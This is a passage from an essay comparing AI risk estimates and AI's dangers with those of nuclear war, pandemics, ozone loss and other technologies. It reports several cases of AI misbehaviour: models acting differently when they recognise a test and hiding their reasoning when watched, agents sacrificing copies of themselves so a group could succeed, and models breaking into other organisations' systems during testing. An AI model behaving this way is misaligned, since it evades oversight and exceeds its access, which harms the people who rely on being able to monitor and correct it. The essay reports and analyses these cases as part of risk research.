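| 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | All causes 1%; AI 0.38% (medians) |
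| 2022 | 80 experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | All causes 6%; AI 3% (medians) |
| 2023 | Subgroups of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power because of AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording (medians) |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Late 2025 | 272 AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
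| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Extinction from AI within a decade | Above 10% |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project (Gan) | Irreversible loss of control over AI, if development goes at full speed | 75% |

### How the tournament's AI forecasts held up

The tournament's participants also forecast events in the near future, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Across several tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had on average given the results that occurred about a 10 percent chance, and the experts about 25 percent.

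This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38 percent somewhat less. People who thought in 2022 that an AI was 13 years away from a school mathematics medal may also have expected little dangerous AI for most of the century. But a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI will advance and still be right about how dangerous it will be. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions, which covered AI and other subjects. The institute also did not find that the most accurate individuals gave consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction.

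In a follow-up project, the institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics to discuss their differences for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Their views of the next thousand years were much closer, and both groups saw a substantial chance that AI would do humanity terrible harm in that time. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would be powerful enough to do it.

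### Why the numbers differ

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. A disaster that costs $100 billion is far short of extinction, since Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. The 75 percent figure applies only if companies develop AI at full speed, so it is not a forecast of what will happen. The time span also matters, because a person's estimate for one decade will usually be lower than their estimate for the whole century.

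Small changes in a question's wording can change survey answers even when the event described is nearly the same. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked about AI causing extinction or a similar disaster gave a median of 5 percent. Others were asked about such a disaster happening because humans could not control AI. That is a narrower event and should be less likely, yet their median was 10 percent. The median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

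Estimates also differ depending on who responds. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes, or who make a career of preventing them, were probably worried already. AI researchers who never think about extinction may be less likely to finish a survey about it, and only about 15 percent of those invited answered the 2023 survey. People whose income depends on AI, however, have a motive to think it safe, which can bias estimates downward.

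Nobody has a track record in predicting human extinction, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who always says 1 percent when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of 100, but on average scores only about 0.0001 worse per question than someone who gives the true chance, and so could easily qualify as a superforecaster.

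People also find small probabilities hard to express. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was a few percent. When others could answer in odds and saw examples of rare events for comparison, the median was below one in ten million. Experts may be less easily swayed, but they too are choosing a number without any data to distinguish 1 percent from 0.01 percent.

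In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. They are right that no policy should depend on whether the risk is 2 percent or 5 percent. But a government that does nothing about a danger is also relying on a judgment about how likely it is. The estimates do at least show that many informed people think the risk from AI is far higher than the risk from natural causes.

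### Are the estimates inflated?

Thorstad thinks most published estimates are much too high. On his blog, he argues that some shrink by orders of magnitude once someone examines the evidence, and that others have very little evidence behind them. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable". Scientists could study asteroids and climate change in detail and found them unlikely to kill everyone, and people worried about extinction then turned to engineered pandemics and AI, which are much harder to study.

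The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives a statistical reason to doubt the highest estimates. Suppose one threat has a 0.25 percent chance of ending humanity and another has a 1 percent chance. If a researcher overestimates the first eightfold, at 2 percent, and judges the second almost correctly, at 1.1 percent, the less dangerous threat will rank higher. The top threat on such a list is therefore likely to be one that somebody overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it is worst for threats with the least evidence.

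To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats and is typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would fall to roughly 200-fold if the typical error were a factor of 10, and to only about fourfold if it were a factor of 3. titotal also assumes that very dangerous threats are rare, with a tenfold increase in danger making a threat ten times less common. That may be true, but it is close to assuming the conclusion. titotal acknowledges that the parameters are very uncertain.

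The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate that comes from one person's ranking of many threats, but a weaker reason to lower one that has separate evidence behind it. AI models have already pursued their tasks in ways that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw, and that evidence doesn't depend on any ranking. It isn't enough to put a percentage on the risk, however, and people who share the same assumptions can all be wrong in the same direction.

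Another reply is that very low estimates also need support. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. This is a fair warning against treating the risk as zero, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 10 percent to one of 0.1 percent. Nor does ignorance of the true risk justify choosing a number in the middle.

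Thorstad's academic papers are mostly about how much good it does to reduce the risk, and the debate over them doesn't settle how likely extinction is. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that leading calculations greatly overstate the benefit. Bentham's Bulldog defends those calculations in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), arguing that the future could contain an enormous number of happy people.

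### Is the risk rising?

If the tournament's estimates are even roughly right, humanity almost certainly faces a greater risk of extinction than it did before 1945. The superforecasters put the risk at 1 percent by 2100, which is about ten times the upper limit of 1 in 870 per century for natural hazards, and the other group's estimate was higher.

It is harder to say whether the risk has risen in the last few years. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers answered nearly the same question about the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Their median answer was 5 percent each time, even though their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

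These answers are consistent if the researchers thought the same danger would arrive earlier, since the yearly risk can then rise while the total over the century stays the same. The yearly risk from AI has probably risen since 2023, because models can do far more and developers still cannot fully control the models' aims. Whether the total has changed depends on what happens after the most dangerous years.

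### A time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilization might go through a dangerous period soon after developing advanced technology. Some would learn to limit what they did and "safely pass through the time of perils", and others would destroy themselves. Ord takes a similar view of humanity.

The difference between a passing danger and a permanent one is enormous. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and only about 1 in 9,000 of surviving fifty. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad makes the same point with a formula. If the risk in each century is always r, humanity can expect to survive for this many more centuries on average:

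(1 − r)/r

If the risk stayed constant at 20 percent per century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average, compared with 999 at 0.1 percent. So anyone who thinks the present risk is very high but still hopes for a long future must expect the risk to fall a great deal, and fairly soon.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a scientist wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei thought that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners might be only a year or two away, and imagined millions of copies working together like a country of geniuses in a data center. He described five kinds of danger: AI that turns against people, terrorists and other attackers who use it to cause mass death, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment,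 and unforeseen side effects.

Amodei called this period a rite of passage and thought humanity's chances were good if it acted carefully. His remedies included better training, research into how models work internally, laws requiring companies to disclose risks, and limits on selling advanced chips to China. He thought it unrealistic to stop AI or slow it much, because other companies or authoritarian states would carry on. Gan cites a later essay from 2026 in which Amodei had come to favor slower gains in capability, which he thought could allow a year or two more for safety work.

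The comparison with adolescence assumes that technological civilizations grow up, which is the very point in dispute. Teenagers grow up because of their biology, and most adults around them have already done so, but nobody has seen a technological civilization do it. Thorstad points out that if new inventions cause the present danger, later and more powerful ones could make it worse.

Thorstad also finds it unclear how greater wisdom would help. He considers what would happen if countries united and cared about all of humanity instead of only their own citizens. A country with 5 percent of the world's people would give extinction at most about twenty times as much weight as it does now, and India and China, with about 17 percent each, only about six times as much. He thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor than that.

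A superintelligence might end the dangerous period if it reliably prevented disasters, a possibility that Thorstad leaves aside. This depends on building it safely and on nobody using it to impose a permanent tyranny.

### Could faster progress be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner give a different reason to expect the danger to pass. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed to find it in pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the danger is temporary, faster technological progress would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged.

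A small example shows the logic. Suppose humanity has to pass through two stages of technology before it is safe. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year in the first stage and 0.5 percent a year in the second, and each stage lasts 50 years at the normal pace. The total risk X adds up the yearly risks, and the chance of survival is e^(−X):

X = 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.005 = 0.30, so the chance of survival is 74 percent

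At double the pace, each stage lasts 25 years. X falls to 0.15, and the chance of survival rises to 86 percent. People would reach the more dangerous stage sooner, so progress would seem to make the world riskier for a while, but they would also leave it sooner. If they stopped all progress in the first stage, they would face a risk of 0.1 percent a year forever. Their chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 37 percent, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

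This example includes only the danger of living with a technology that already exists. Developing a new technology can also be dangerous, as with a virus experiment or the first test of a powerful AI. Suppose these development steps add 0.20 to the total at the normal pace. If speed doesn't affect their safety, they add 0.20 at any pace, but if doubling the pace doubles the danger of each step, they add 0.40 at double the pace and 0.80 at four times.

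| Pace of progress | Survival with no danger from new steps | Survival if haste does not affect the steps | Survival if haste makes the steps more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Normal | 74% | 61% | 61% |
| Double | 86% | 70% | 58% |
| Four times | 93% | 76% | 42% |

In the last column, the best pace is about 1.2 times normal, and going much faster or slower is worse. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage describing this case from a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. In this case, the safest growth rate is limited but above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. The newsletter goes much further than the paper and tells executives that the only safe direction is forward.

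The assumption that decides the matter is that protection speeds up along with technology. In the example, humanity became safe when it reached a certain level of technology, however quickly it got there. Suppose instead that governments need 100 years to learn how to control the dangerous technology, whatever the pace of invention. At double the pace, people would spend 25 years in the first stage and 75 in the second:

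X = 25 × 0.001 + 75 × 0.005 = 0.40, so the chance of survival is 67 percent

Faster progress now lowers the chance of survival from 74 to 67 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a similar case, in which safety policy follows a fixed timetable and acceleration makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Their more hopeful conclusion assumes that policymakers balance consumption and safety as well as possible. They write in the 2024 abstract that acceleration typically raises the risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration directly adds to the danger.

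There are good reasons to doubt that policy keeps up. When one country pays for safety, every country benefits, so each has a motive to leave the expense to others. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also say that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from falling. Thorstad adds that spending on safety can create new dangers, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one toward it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that the danger from advanced AI depends on competition and institutions as well as on the technology.

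Even if machines invent ten times as fast, people cannot think ten times as fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the changes of the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. AI advisers might speed up some decisions, but elections, treaties and public debate would still take time.

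Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about technology as a whole, their result does not mean that AI companies should hurry. They say it has no bearing on whether to slow particular kinds of AI, or on how strictly governments should regulate the use of existing AI.

Gan models such a targeted delay, using the AI Futures Project's judgments about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it could improve. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk that people lose control. In Gan's alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then carries out its original development plan up to a year late. Because its computing power has grown by then, the plan takes a smaller share of it, and the company can use the rest for more safety research. The risk falls to 8 percent,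 and customers lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

The benefit comes from using the delay for safety research. A company that only waited would leave its existing models running for longer, and their danger would continue to add up. Gan's figures also depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In the scenario, the most advanced model's danger would have to be halved almost six times to meet a limit of about 1 percent a month. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months of a company's entire computing power, so this would take about 17 months. Nobody has measured how long a halving really takes, and if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, a one-year delay would not be enough.

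## What the cases share, and what sets robots and AI apart

Powerful technologies are dangerous in similar ways. Their effects can spread around the world, and they can often cause harm without anyone intending it. AI shares most of its worrying features with germs, nuclear weapons or fossil fuels. Unlike them, a capable AI could pursue unintended aims and change its plans when people tried to stop it. Robots can't do this unless AI controls them.

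| Case | How could the harm reach everyone? | Who or what must act? | What limits it? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Soot darkens the sky and ruins harvests | Governments, perhaps after a false alarm | Some countries could still grow food, and the soot falls out within about a decade | Good on the effects of soot, disputed on how much would rise |
| Ozone loss | CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere | Companies and customers, without meaning harm | A treaty that ended nearly all production | Very good: direct measurements |
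| Climate change | Heat, failed harvests and perhaps war | Almost everyone, without meaning harm | Cooler regions stay habitable | Very good on warming, poor on social collapse |
| Engineered pandemic | Infection passes from person to person | An attacker or a careless laboratory | Isolation, natural resistance, milder strains | Fair: past epidemics and accidents |
| Mirror bacteria | They multiply in soil, water and living bodies | A laboratory that builds and releases them | Nobody can build one, and they might spread poorly | Indirect |
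| Self-copying nanomachines | Copies consume living things | Someone who builds and releases the first one | Heat, scarce ingredients, no working design | Calculations only |
| Armed robots | Drones hunt people one by one | A government or group with a vast arsenal | Production, range and human crews | Good on today's drones |
| Robots that build robots | Machines take over the economy's physical work | Companies, then perhaps an AI | No factory makes all its own parts | Economic models and early products |
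| Superintelligent AI | Any of the routes above, or a new one | The AI itself, once people have built it | It does not exist yet and would at first need people | Real misbehavior by weaker models |
| Gradual dependence | People lose control of economies and states | Almost everyone, without meaning harm | Votes, property and resistance | History and simple models |

In most of these cases, some people would be safe because they live far from the danger. Mirror bacteria and superintelligence are the main exceptions, because either might reach even remote places. The evidence is also weakest for the most serious threats. Nobody has observed any of the threats that might kill everyone, while ozone loss and warming are the best measured and look survivable.

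### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

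He illustrates the danger with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

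Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. A government could close university physics departments, but some students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

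The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

- Police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
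- No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

A little arithmetic shows why a tiny residual could be enough. If N people are able to cause a disaster, and each independently has a chance p of choosing to, the chance that at least one does so is:

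1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person able to cause a catastrophe with a technology has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. If 1,000 specialists have the ability, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 0.1 percent. With a million people it is 63 percent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 percent. Halving each person's chance would halve the danger from the specialists, but with ten million people the overall chance would still be over 99 percent. Screening people for dangerous motives therefore works best while a technology is still difficult to use.

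Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. That share of the population is more than twice the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu combined, but about seven billion people would survive. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what could justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance, and a disaster on this scale might justify them.

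The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened humanity's existence. Xia and colleagues estimate, for example, that a war between India and Pakistan with 250 weapons would kill more than 20 percent of the world's people but leave billions alive. Bostrom mentions a separate version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but most of his argument concerns the weaker version. He leaves open whether the weaker version is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

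### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom groups vulnerabilities by why people would cause the damage. He himself classifies the race to superintelligence and suggests that drone swarms might belong in the same group. The table's other classifications follow from his definitions.

| Type | What goes wrong | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Engineered pathogens; mirror bacteria and nanomachines if they became easy to make |
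| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear war, drone swarms, the race to superintelligence |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | CFCs, carbon dioxide, gradual dependence on machines |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Responsible people use a technology without realizing what it will do | Mirror bacteria, if nobody had noticed the danger |

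None of these cases is a proven black ball, since that would require devastation to be extremely likely. For example, a safe first strike, in which the attacker escapes retaliation, has been difficult since the 1960s because an attacker can't expect to find and sink all of the other side's missile submarines.

The burning atmosphere is hard to classify. Bostrom imagines that the physicists had found a 1 percent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get one first. Competition would then have been as much a cause of the disaster as bad luck. He sees the same problem in the race to superintelligence, where a leading company may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and letting a less careful rival take the lead.

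AI could contribute to every type. It might help a terrorist design a disease, or help a navy track enemy submarines, making a first strike look safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

A misaligned superintelligence fits Bostrom's scheme less well, because his types all describe what people do. The race explains why somebody might launch such an AI but not what happens afterward. Perfect policing could catch a person building a bomb, but it would be little help against an AI that had already escaped its developers. The police would have to stop the developers before the launch.

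### The dangers of total surveillance

Bostrom doubts that the world could stop inventing things or change human motives enough to be safe. He favors delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but if attack remained easier than defense, he thinks this would only delay the danger. He thinks full protection requires extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above the national level.

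Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings and alert an officer to suspicious behavior, and the officer could send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimated that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

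He does not recommend building it. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control ready for the first ruler who wants to misuse it, and of a world government that nobody could replace. He still thinks the system might be worth the risk if a black ball were likely. A careful project with several independent bodies guarding access might also be less dangerous than one built in a hurry by frightened governments.

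The low threshold for devastation makes this trade much less attractive. Humanity could recover from losing 15 percent of its people, terrible as that would be, but it might never recover from a worldwide tyranny that watched every conversation, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe. A government could therefore cause an existential catastrophe while preventing a lesser one. Surveillance within countries would also do little to prevent a first strike, since the governments conducting the surveillance would be the ones launching the missiles.

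In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the urn is misleading because invention is not random. Each technology grows out of others, so researchers could map these connections, much as strategy games show players a "tech tree", and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares such researchers to a car mechanic, who can tell which group of parts has probably failed without knowing every part.

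Mirror bacteria support his view, since scientists recognized the danger at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them. CFCs count against it, because industry had produced them for more than 40 years before anyone worked out that they damage the ozone layer. A map also wouldn't stop a country that wanted the weapon it showed.

Ćirković also worries that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If tighter control radicalizes more people, governments may respond with still tighter control. The effect is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how often it happens, and Aum Shinrikyo, the group that came closest to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, arose in democratic Japan.

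The ozone treaty is a better reason to doubt that extraordinary control is necessary. Governments solved a worldwide problem to which everyone contributed a little, without creating a world government or making people wear surveillance cameras. But the solution was unusually cheap, and nobody had a military reason to cheat.

### Which features belong only to AI?

People who call AI unique point to several features, most of which have close parallels.

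**AI is built for profit**, like CFCs and the fossil fuel industry. Competition also puts a careful company at a disadvantage. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026). A few companies make the most powerful AI systems, as a few made CFCs, so governments know whom to regulate. But other businesses increasingly depend on AI, as they do on fossil fuels, so giving it up would be expensive. Nuclear weapons are different because governments order them and nobody sells them to the public.

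**It is easy to copy.** Joy feared this feature most, and germs have it too. Germs need only a host, whereas a large AI model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. But germs mutate as they spread, while every copy of a model can be identical and work on the same plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes an investigation that METR published in August 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's agents sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed. Bacteria sometimes die in ways that help their relatives, but they can't agree on a new strategy.

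**AI is general.** Electricity and computers are general too, and armies use both, while a bomb can do little except explode. Generality makes AI harder to defend against because an attacker who fails with one method can ask it for another. The danger then still comes from the attacker. Unlike electricity, though, AI might choose the method itself, which would be a different sort of danger.

**AI speeds up other dangerous technologies.** Computers did this from the start. One of the first large jobs for ENIAC, an early American computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann argued that useful and dangerous science cannot be separated. AI may do more than earlier computers because it can also supply advice and skill. AI Frontiers' *We’re Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (2026) warns that most tests involve beginners, although experts with AI could be far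 more dangerous.

AI can also speed up its own development, which no bomb or germ can do by design. The Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. That guess relies on Anthropic's own measure of ability, and the article also cites economists who find that each further gain takes more resources. This feedback is unusual, but it doesn't by itself make AI dangerous.

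**No calculation can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe.** The same is true of mirror bacteria, because nobody can calculate how a new organism would fare in every soil and sea. Physicists could rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere because nitrogen obeys known laws and they could deliberately overstate the danger in their calculations. Engineers can also estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves will fail, and American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI companies for comparing their technology to nuclear technology while choosing their own limits on risk. Whoever set such a limit, nobody could yet calculate whether a superintelligence met it.

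Testing is a poor substitute for calculation because AI models, unlike nitrogen, can recognize a test and behave differently. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

**AI pursues aims and adapts to countermeasures.** This is the strongest candidate for a feature unique to AI. Nuclear weapons do neither. Germs adapt, as antibiotic resistance shows, but evolution has no foresight. A bacterium cannot learn that a hospital has ordered a new drug and hide until the supply runs out, but a capable AI might be able to do something similar.

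The enemies who could plan ahead against people have always been other people, who needed food, aged, and usually wanted some of humanity to survive. A misaligned superintelligence could combine a human enemy's ability to plan with a computer program's ability to copy itself, and it might not need people at all. No other technology in the table has this combination. Today's models have it only in a weak form, since those that broke into real systems in 2026 were still trying to finish assigned tasks.

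Another argument that AI is unique doesn't depend on rebellion. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo's view that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth because its stated goal is to reduce human agency. This is too strong for most AI products, which people buy to get more done. Thermostats and autopilots also took over small decisions long ago. But letting AI govern would go much further, because AI would then determine which decisions people still make.

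### Are robots special too?

A robot without advanced AI has few of these features, and an industrial robot has fewer than a germ. Companies do build robots for profit, and laboratory robots can speed up biology. But a welding arm follows a fixed program and cannot work around a locked gate. Each copy is expensive because it needs its own motors and steel, and engineers can test the arm for the one job it does.

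Armed robots could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, but even this is not entirely new, since a small number of people can already kill millions with nuclear missiles. Unlike missiles, drones would let a ruler choose the victims and keep the city intact, which makes them more useful for tyranny than for causing human extinction.

Giving an AI a body can even slow its progress. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, played against itself and within hours could beat the best players. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. A superintelligence might learn faster from each attempt, but it would still have to wait for cars to move and parts to wear out.

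Robots matter mainly because they could keep AI running without human help. They are a special case only in combination with AI.

### The argument that AI is normal

The fullest case against treating AI as unique is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

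"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it and organizations learn to use them. Electric motors barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories first had to change their layout and the way people worked. The risk of serious harm from errors further slows the adoption of AI in hospitals, banks and airlines. If AI spreads at this pace, people will have time to find its faults and write rules.

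Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They think people can limit what an AI can reach, however capable it becomes. They would give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. A badly designed machine should fail early. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the company would redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

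On this view, nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. An accident at a power station does most of its damage nearby, so countries have little reason to race to build unsafe plants. Competition can even reward care. Of four self-driving car companies, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and did best, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of the comparison.

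They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out that impact. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement could show that it will never happen.

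### Replies and later evidence

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier inventions, because a technology can spread as slowly as electricity at first and still do things electricity never could. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the whole framework more directly. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control can make up for bad aims, and that speculative risks should get lower priority.

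The 1942 fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a useful test of that last point. It was a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because the true chance was zero and research could show it. The right response was to do the research before testing the bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI's risks, but they oppose restrictions based on fears that reasonable people can reject. That rule is sensible for most technologies, but it is dangerous if an irreversible mistake could happen before the research is finished.

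The 2026 break-ins do not fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power, because nobody had decided to give Anthropic's models access to other organizations' systems. They expect the risks to come mainly from AI that organizations have adopted, but these attacks happened during testing. However, people noticed the break-ins, investigated them and added safeguards, much as they do after accidents with other technologies.

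Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on doubting that superintelligence, as usually described, makes sense. They expect people working with AI to keep up with AI alone in most fields, but not in chess, because speed matters so much there. Chess looks less exceptional now that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They could still be right about elections and persuasion, where they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people.

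Kapoor and Narayanan have made some concessions. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed their view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and they responded in May with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal, but thinks its dangers are abnormal because developers can't foresee a model's new abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry, though he still expected bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades.

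Their account is therefore convincing about jobs and everyday products, and it gives good reasons to expect that people will have time to resist gradual dependence. It is much weaker for an AI that becomes dangerous inside the company that built it, because slow adoption by customers gives no protection in that case.

### Which nuclear controls would work for AI?

Much of nuclear arms control depends on the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium, since inspectors can look for the plants that make them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

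Advanced chips come closest. Only a few plants make them, so export controls can slow down a country that wants to train the most powerful models. But the same chips are also used for games, hospitals and weather forecasts, and once a model's files are public, limits on training can't stop it from spreading. Export controls might delay a dangerous ability by months, which is useful if defenders spend the time preparing, but they can't prevent it permanently.

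Compliance with an AI treaty would also be hard to check. The US–Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which satellites could see. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. The New Indian Express points out that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A treaty on self-improving AI would therefore need inspectors inside the companies or monitoring equipment in the chips, and governments would have to trust them. Dario Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the leading companies would be a start.

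Deterrence applies only partly to AI. It could discourage one government from attacking another with AI, because both have cities to lose. It does not stop a person who is willing to die, and it would do little against an AI with copies in many countries and unknown aims, since nobody could be sure what losses it would try to avoid.

The less famous nuclear controls suit AI best. Governments can require a license before a company operates something dangerous, give independent inspectors the power to shut it down, set up hotlines for accidents, and keep people in charge of launching missiles. All of these controls would help whether or not AI is unique.

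### Which biological controls would work for AI?

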